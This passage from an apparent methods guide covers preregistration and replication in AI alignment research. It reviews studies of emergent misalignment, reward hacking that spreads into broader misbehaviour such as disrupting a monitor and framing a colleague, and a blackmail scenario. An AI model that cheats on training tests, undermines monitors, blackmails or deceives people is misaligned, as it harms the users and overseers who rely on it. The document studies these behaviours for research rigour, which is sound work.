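| Sampling | Temperature 1, at most 2,000 tokens, one response per scenario in each arm. |
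| Scenarios | 240 new ones, none a rewording of another. The registration contains a digital fingerprint of the file, so the scenarios can stay private until the test. |
| Judge | Exact version and full prompt. The judge is not told which arm a response came from. People also label both arms' responses to 80 random scenarios. |
| Exclusions | A refusal counts as harmless. The team reruns an empty or cut-off response once. If that fails, it drops the scenario from both arms and reports how often this happened in each. |
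| Primary outcome | The difference between the two misbehaviour rates, according to the judge. |
| Test | Exact McNemar's test, two-sided, at the 5% level, run once after all 240 scenarios. |
| Secondary outcome | Needless refusals of 700 harmless requests, with a non-inferiority margin of 3 points. |
| Exploratory | Results by type of scenario. |
| Pilot history | Twenty drafts of each prompt, two judge prompts and two models, all tried on 50 development scenarios. The chosen drafts scored 12% and 20% there. |

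With 240 scenarios, the test has roughly 85% power to detect an 8-point difference if the arms' results differ in 16% of scenarios. The team should plan around 8 points only if that is the smallest difference that would justify the longer prompt, not because the pilot showed it.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Ordinary preregistration is weak when the model is already available, because a team can run the whole experiment privately, keep the version that works, register it, and run it again. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a precise description of which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers outside the model's developer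 can't tune a prompt on it before its release.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI, and they assumed people had written all of them. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, when the later day actually had fewer in about half the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

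Most hacks did not work on the next model: 17 of 23 failed on the reviews (73.9%), and 32 of 44 failed on the diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment in March 2026, and the first eligible model to appear was Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one. This fits the earlier results, but the 95% interval for that failure rate is 49% to 97%, even if we treat the seven combinations as independent.

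The base rate makes the diary result less impressive. Only 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would have fallen short 76% of the time. Finding a hack on one model therefore gave almost no information about the next. Many of these hacks were probably luck, since a model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about three times in ten. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, Thomas and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance.

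The protocol works well against this kind of luck, because luck does not carry over to a new model. It works less well against a prompt that biases many models in the same direction. The peer reviews provide slight evidence of such bias, since 26% of hacks carried over while only 12% of all usable combinations crossed the threshold. In an alignment study, a judge that scores the tone of the principles as good behaviour would favour those principles on the next model too.

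A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over and the plans are independent, five registrations give about an 80% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags near-duplicates and that another, the Open Science Framework (OSF), eventually makes registrations public.

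For someone who registered on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next eligible model was only 10.3 days. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

Alignment researchers would need an extra condition, because a new model may behave too well to show any difference, as GPT-5.5 did in the blackmail scenario. The invented team could register that a model is eligible only if it misbehaves in 10% to 60% of the development scenarios with no prompt. Steering and fine-tuning also require access to the model's activations or weights, so the team might have to wait for the next open-weight model.

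### Two sets of questions about emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues, in *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

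In the referees' reports, which *Nature* published, one referee wanted more questions "given how much misalignment drops on the preregistered prompts", and noted that the rate on those prompts was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. On this reading, the main figure reflects a few questions that produced unusually high rates of misalignment in one unusually susceptible model.

Betley and colleagues replied that they had registered the 48 questions to show that the effect was not an artefact of the first eight, and that the effect had persisted. They consider the exact rate unimportant because it varies with the model and the question. They also pointed to higher scores for misalignment on two public benchmarks, and to a newer model, GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the registered questions much more often than GPT-4o.

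Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. A 6% rate on new questions is good evidence that the effect exists, if control models misbehave clearly less often on them. It is also a better estimate of how often the model would misbehave on other questions of this kind than 20% is. The 20% was not necessarily a fluke, because some questions provoke more misaligned answers than others, and a rerun of the original eight might well give 20% again.

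The number of questions needed to test an intervention depends on the baseline rate. Detecting an intervention that halves the rate takes about 200 independent questions per arm if the baseline is 20%, but about 750 if it is 6%. A team that planned for a 20% baseline when the true one was 6% would probably miss an intervention that halved the rate.

### A forecast with two sets of changes

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a registration whose plan had to change. The researchers, working at OpenAI, wanted to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in real use. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they compared these predictions with the rates in real conversations.

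They registered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would predict better than assuming that each rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The second was that it would predict better than an estimate based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests built from requests that had caused trouble before. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

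The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. By then the model was in public use, but according to Williams and colleagues nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The amendment changed the predictions but not the hypotheses, categories, measurement period or tests.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. Someone had also miscopied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured the simulation, and the team corrected them.

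| Version of the analysis | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version of the analysis supports the primary hypothesis, which concerned the comparison with the previous model's rates. The p-value for the comparison against Challenging Prompts is below 0.05 in the final version, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. An audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted.

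Because of the registration, readers can see that the evidence against Challenging Prompts depends on which version they use. They can also see that the corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, which makes the corrections easier to trust. Without the registration, readers might have seen only the last row of the table.

The registration also helps readers judge a more favourable comparison in the paper. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The registered hypotheses did not include this split, which depends on the outcomes. A baseline of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed.

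### When only some of the studies are registered

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested safety instructions in simulated groups of ten AI agents. Giving the instructions to more of the agents reduced an index of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

The abstract describes four preregistered studies, but according to the methods section, the first, which found the reversal, was exploratory. Its four hypotheses came from a pilot, and the main experiment confirmed none of them. The Japanese result had a p-value of 0.038, which is weak evidence for an effect that nobody had predicted.

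Fukui registered the second study, which covered 16 languages, between its exploratory and confirmatory stages. Fukui registered the third study before collecting data, and also registered the fourth, documenting two updates to the registration after having to substitute models. In the fourth study, the benefit in English appeared in all three model families, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. Readers should therefore give more weight to the benefit in English than to a general claim about Japanese. A paper that mixes exploratory and confirmatory studies should label each one in the abstract.

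### Speed, exploration and secret trials

Registration mostly adds the work of deciding on the analysis early, because a team needs to write its prompts, settings and judging rules anyway. Many researchers still feel that their field moves too fast for it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a quick method. Before collecting data, the researchers saved their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in a version-control system, which records every change to a file. If they later found a flaw, they left the original file in place. Their program also checked the model's version after every call and stopped if it had changed.

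A record of the plan is convincing only if outsiders can see it before the experiment starts, because the owner of a private repository can rewrite its history. A public registry avoids this problem and takes little longer. Vaid, for example, preregistered all 17 experiments in a study of cheating among agents.

Others worry that fixed plans discourage discovery. Much alignment research begins when someone notices a model doing something strange, and no plan could have anticipated that. Vaccaro agrees that such work is valuable and asks only that researchers label it as exploratory. A team can explore for months and register just the final comparison. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated papers in psychology and neuroscience. The researchers judged registered reports more rigorous than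 standard papers and no less novel or creative.

Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who argue that when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because researchers can run hundreds of versions and nobody will know. Publishing the code lets others rerun the final version but does not reveal the versions that failed.

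Preregistration cannot stop a dishonest team from running secret trials and lying about its pilot history. Stronger protection comes from testing on something the team could not have had when it registered, such as the next model or scenarios that an outside group writes afterwards. The outside scenarios may suit alignment studies better, because the team can keep studying the model it cares about.

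A shared registry would address the separate problem that researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, proposes a registry linked to a journal that would promise to publish results whether or not the method worked. The post also lists serious drawbacks. Good reviewers may have better uses for their time, companies would keep some work private, and a public list could draw attention to dangerous research. It concludes that the full scheme is probably not worthwhile, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results.

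The parapsychology registry has handled almost 100 studies since 2012, which shows that a small field can run a reviewed registry. It also allows people to count missing results. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, eight had not yet reported results and five had been discontinued. Alignment researchers could get part of this benefit by registering safety experiments under a common label in an existing registry, and by reserving outside review for the few comparisons that developers are likely to act on.

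## Open prompts, open data and independent replication

A registered plan records what a team intended to do, but readers need the team's prompts, model responses and code to check what it did. Someone else has to repeat the work to find out whether the finding holds elsewhere.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means rerunning the original code, prompts or data to see whether the results match the reported numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, a new implementation or new models. Researchers do not use these terms consistently, so it helps to check how a paper uses them.

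A successful reproduction shows that the published numbers follow from the published materials. Attempting one can expose a bug or a mislabelled arm, but a judge biased toward one arm will bias the rerun in the same way. A replication tests the claim itself, but the reason for a failure is often unclear, because the second team may have made a mistake or changed something that matters.

If a team has saved its responses, anyone can recompute the rates and should get exactly the same numbers. New responses will differ by chance. In the invented study, the variance within scenarios was 0.10 for the instruction and about 0.046 for the principles. Two runs on the same 50 scenarios would therefore give gaps that differ with a standard error of

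$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (0.10 + 0.046)}{50}} \approx 0.076.$$

If the first run gives a gap of 8 points, a second could easily give anything from −7 to +23 points, so a rerun with no gap would not contradict the original. The useful test is whether the two gaps differ by more than chance allows, which can't be determined by checking whether both are significant.

### What a release needs

| Item | What it lets other people do |
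|---|---|
| Every prompt, word for word | Rerun each arm, and judge whether the baseline was a fair rival |
| Every response, labelled with its scenario, arm and run | Recompute paired differences and clustered errors, or apply another judge |
| The judge's version, prompt and individual verdicts | Measure the judge's errors separately in each arm |
| Code, with the versions of all the software it uses | Find bugs and repeat the analysis |
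| Exact model versions, settings and dates | Know which model the result concerns |
| Trained weights and training data | Test the same models on new scenarios, or retrain them with new seeds |

A model's responses are usually the most valuable item to release, because they remain usable after the model is retired. In the study of profit instructions, So released the prompts, judging instructions, code and coded results for all 3,600 trials, but not the models' raw answers and reasoning. Readers can therefore recompute the 6.8-point effect exactly, but they cannot give the original answers to a different judge, and they have to request the human audit data. Rerunning the main experiment costs about $123, but providers have since retired several of the models, so exact reproduction depends on the released data.

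### Why hosted models defeat exact reruns

Many studies use models that run on a company's servers. The company may replace the model behind a general name such as "GPT-4", and it eventually withdraws old versions. OpenAI states that a dated version stays the same, but according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), nobody has yet shown how well this holds. Even an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt.

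A model update during a comparison can also spoil the results. If the invented team tested the instruction in March and the principles in April, an update between the two tests would look like an effect of the principles. Alternating between the arms, scenario by scenario, prevents this. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids both updates and withdrawal, as long as someone keeps a copy.

Angermeir and colleagues tested how often published results can be reproduced. They examined 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those had materials that looked complete, and only five of the 18 were fit to run. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, spending at most $500 per study. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

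Their criterion was whether the published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of the repeat runs.

| Measure | Published | 95% range of repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs translated correctly from Python | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Programs translated correctly from Go | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Precision in detecting security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Accuracy in detecting security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3% to 53.8% |

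About one figure in 20 should fall outside such a range by chance. In a study of text-search patterns written by models, 21 of 26 did, far more than chance would explain. But the translation study had not recorded which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The 30-point shortfall could come from a difference in version, so it does not show that the original number was wrong. The precision figure ranged from 50% to 82% over identical runs, so the published value counts as reproduced, but so would a wide range of other values.

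Most of the 85 articles failed for ordinary reasons. Thirty-five provided no code or data, another 15 provided too little to use, and eight did not name the model. Of 16 articles with a badge certifying that their materials were reusable, eight did not meet the badge's requirements a year later. The withdrawal of models was the only major obstacle specific to commercial systems. These proportions may not hold in alignment research, but any team can apply the same remedy by recording a version number and testing its own package on a clean computer before publishing it.

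### Repeating Anthropic's result on open models

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not rerun the experiment because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to repeat the result with open models. They call it a reproduction, but it is a replication by the definitions above, since the models, tasks and training code were new.

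The experiment used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers describing the same cheats. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever its program passed the tests, even if it had cheated. A control arm received identical reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats did not work.

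The first half of Anthropic's finding replicated well. When the prompt included the cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat with each of two training seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misalignment that followed was much less even. These are the rates for the document-trained models that learned to cheat.

| Model and seed | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Published average |
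|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

One test, framing a colleague, dominates the averages and accounts for 84% of the total for Olmo 7B with seed 1. On the other three tests, seed 1 averages 4.0% and the other seed averages 7.0%, so their order reverses.

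Random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between the seeds. The rates on that test are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 responses per model. If so, the 95% interval for the gap is 13 to 39 points. The two training runs produced different models, and a team that trained with only one seed would have reported either 65% or 39%.

Because Golechha and colleagues published the separate rates, readers can also check the averages. Each average is the sum of the four rates divided by six. The replication dropped two of the original study's six tests and seems to have counted them as zeros. This makes every average a third smaller than the mean of the four rates, but it does not change which model looks worse.

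Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. Olmo 7B had the highest rates in the table, but its control had also become more misaligned, so cheating can explain less of the increase.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, did not raise misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found a significant rise in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but no significant change in the two smaller models. Where the documents do raise misalignment, comparing the final model with the original model would attribute to cheating an effect partly caused by the documents.

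### Which differences could explain the results

The most obvious explanation for the early rise is the concentration of the documents. Anthropic reported results for several degrees of dilution with ordinary text, while the replication mostly used the documents undiluted. Training a model on about 150 million tokens about cheating and nothing else may change it in ways that training on a diluted mix would not. The new judge is a less likely explanation, because it scored the models both before and after this training.

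The judge could account for some of the low rates, however. Anthropic's judging instructions worked well for Claude, but Golechha and colleagues found that a judge following them marked confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misaligned. The researchers switched to a single strict judge that flags only clear ill intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. They also removed one test because most open models lacked the skill needed to fail it, and another because it counted "I do not have goals" as misaligned. These changes are sensible, but they mean the results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages.

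Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, or may have a weaker sense of self and so not infer "I am bad" from "I do bad things". They also suspect that the training tasks played a part, since a model can memorise three cheats without learning to cheat in general. They skipped several stages of commercial training, including the one that shapes a model's character.

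A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour during reinforcement learning may also affect the results. With a higher penalty, models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt, and misalignment was lower. Only a few runs support this, and the penalty cannot explain the uneven rates in the table, where it was set to zero.

The replication changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Some could be tested separately with little effort. Anyone with Anthropic's judging instructions can apply them to the institute's published transcripts, which would isolate the effect of the judge without training a model. Anthropic could also train a Claude model on the institute's public tasks. If that model showed strong misalignment, the tasks would not be the reason for the weaker result.

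### Emergent misalignment in other hands

The related finding that training a model on insecure code makes it malicious outside coding has had many independent tests, of widely varying quality. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is the most thorough. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and replaced the original questions with 240 unfinished sentences that do not invite a harmful ending. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, where misalignment was 13 points higher on the new items and 23 points higher on a test of deception.

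Among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three more showed it with one seed, and seven showed it with neither. This probably understates how many models are susceptible. If each seed had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, a susceptible model would show a significant effect with both seeds only 25% of the time. In all three models with one significant result, the other seed also produced an effect in the same direction, though it was not significant.

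Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. With 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the correlation comes mostly from the largest models. The training data matter at least as much as size. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same items, though some of those items concern safety and harm, which relate directly to the advice.

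Several smaller studies fit this picture. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families tested, including Qwen3-235B. This is useful support, although it relies on the eight questions the original team picked out. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B on insecure code and saw their average rise by about 4 points, with little change on the original questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson that found rates well under 1% in open models. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, a range in which Schreiber and Goldstein also found little.

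Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, call the phenomenon robust because their new data sets produce it more consistently than earlier ones did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls it brittle. Its experiments also induced misalignment, and a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct it, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. The two descriptions are compatible, since an effect can be easy to produce with the right data and still depend on details that researchers did not mean to vary. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that susceptibility among eight open models spanned almost the whole range of its scale.

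The weakest evidence comes from *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, one person's failed attempt to reproduce the result. Working with limited hardware, the experimenter stored a 32-billion-parameter model's weights at low precision during training. The trained model answered 57% of questions with code, even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The control, trained on secure code, did so 54% of the time, so the problem affected both arms. The experimenter suggests that emergent misalignment may require training all the weights, but Schreiber and Goldstein report that the original used LoRA, the same lightweight method as the replication. The attempt is a useful warning about this training set-up but weak evidence against emergent misalignment.

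The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein checked intermediate versions of their models and found that misalignment from insecure code appeared late, when the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task. Their single pass through the data took 43 updates. The one-person attempt also made a single pass, but with much smaller batches, which works out to about 1,500 updates. Describing both only as "one epoch" would hide this difference. Anyone testing a remedy for emergent misalignment should first show, with several seeds, that the chosen model and recipe produce it.

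### How often anyone checks

Navaie looked for independent verification in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 27.8%, and one person did all the coding. A replication usually appears after the paper it tests, so looking for citations in the original paper must miss some checks. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, but only one met the pilot's standard for transparency. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

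*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an online post, proposes a paid team to replicate AI safety research. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then check whether the claim still holds with proper statistics, fair baselines and other models. It would choose papers based on their influence, how much other research depends on them, how fragile their results look, how recent they are and what they would cost to repeat. If the original researchers disagreed with the team's findings, it would publish their comments alongside. Choosing papers that look fragile is a good use of money, but it means that the share of papers that fail to replicate will not be representative of the field.

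Readers of the post raised good doubts. One asked for a recent example in which an early replication would have saved a lot of wasted research. The example given in reply was an older paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose researchers had themselves acknowledged that parts of the write-up were misleading. Other readers thought that AI companies already test any technique they intend to use, or that important results attract scrutiny anyway. The post's author doubted that companies do this, noted that any such tests were not public, and argued that if replication waits until a result is famous, other researchers will already have built on it. One example is thin support for the plan, but replications that confirm a result are also useful, because researchers need to know which results they can rely on.

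The team became Second Look Research and ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026. According to its report *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the fellows found that some papers had incomplete code, some had code whose settings differed from the paper, and some had no public code at all. Once they had a working version, adding a new model took a single command or a short request to an AI assistant. Second Look Research now proposes to repeat selected experiments whenever a new model appears, usually for less than $5,000 per paper. It has already extended Google's work on monitoring models' written reasoning to GPT-5.5, and the result still held.

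A commenter pointed out that later models may train on a published paper and recognise its scenarios. If the experiments are rerun on those models, a drop in misbehaviour could be due only to that exposure. Second Look Research replied that it could build private versions of the most important experiments, but that this would take a lot of time.

AI can reduce the labour of replication. Claude Opus 4.6 ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the code for the UK AI Security Institute's replication. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), a study of social-science research, AI working alone had a reproduction rate of 37%. Human teams with AI help did no measurably better than teams without it, and they caught fewer major errors. Newer models will probably do better than 37% on their own. The errors that AI-assisted teams missed are a reason to have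 a person read the code even when the numbers match.

Replicators also need somewhere to publish. The Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open to all submissions in October. It welcomes refutations of published results, and its reviewers are supposed to alert readers when a paper's code or data are missing. But it seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model or data set disappeared, and it turns away evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance. So although a refutation of a general claim would fit, a careful confirmation that one prompt lowers one misbehaviour rate probably would not.

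### When a team cannot publish everything

Some materials should stay private. Test items lose their value if developers train on them, real conversations contain personal information, and detailed records of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Companies also want to keep their training methods secret, but this is a weaker reason to withhold materials when they use the results to argue that a product is safe.

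*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require controlled disclosure and narrower claims in risky cases instead of waiving reproducibility. Navaie says a team that withholds something should state what it is withholding, why, how it has compensated, how outsiders can get access, and what would make it reconsider.

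Outside evaluators with access can fill part of the gap. For example, Anthropic could let an evaluator apply the UK institute's strict judge to Anthropic's saved transcripts without releasing Claude's weights. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, and they would need to know who chose the questions and whether the company could block publication. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that external assessments "remain limited and non-standardised".

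The invented team has an easier problem, because only its scenarios are sensitive. It can publish both prompts, the code and every verdict under neutral labels. It can also release half of the scenarios with the models' responses, and give the other half privately to an outside group to rerun both arms. The private half can still be used to test models that may have trained on the public half.
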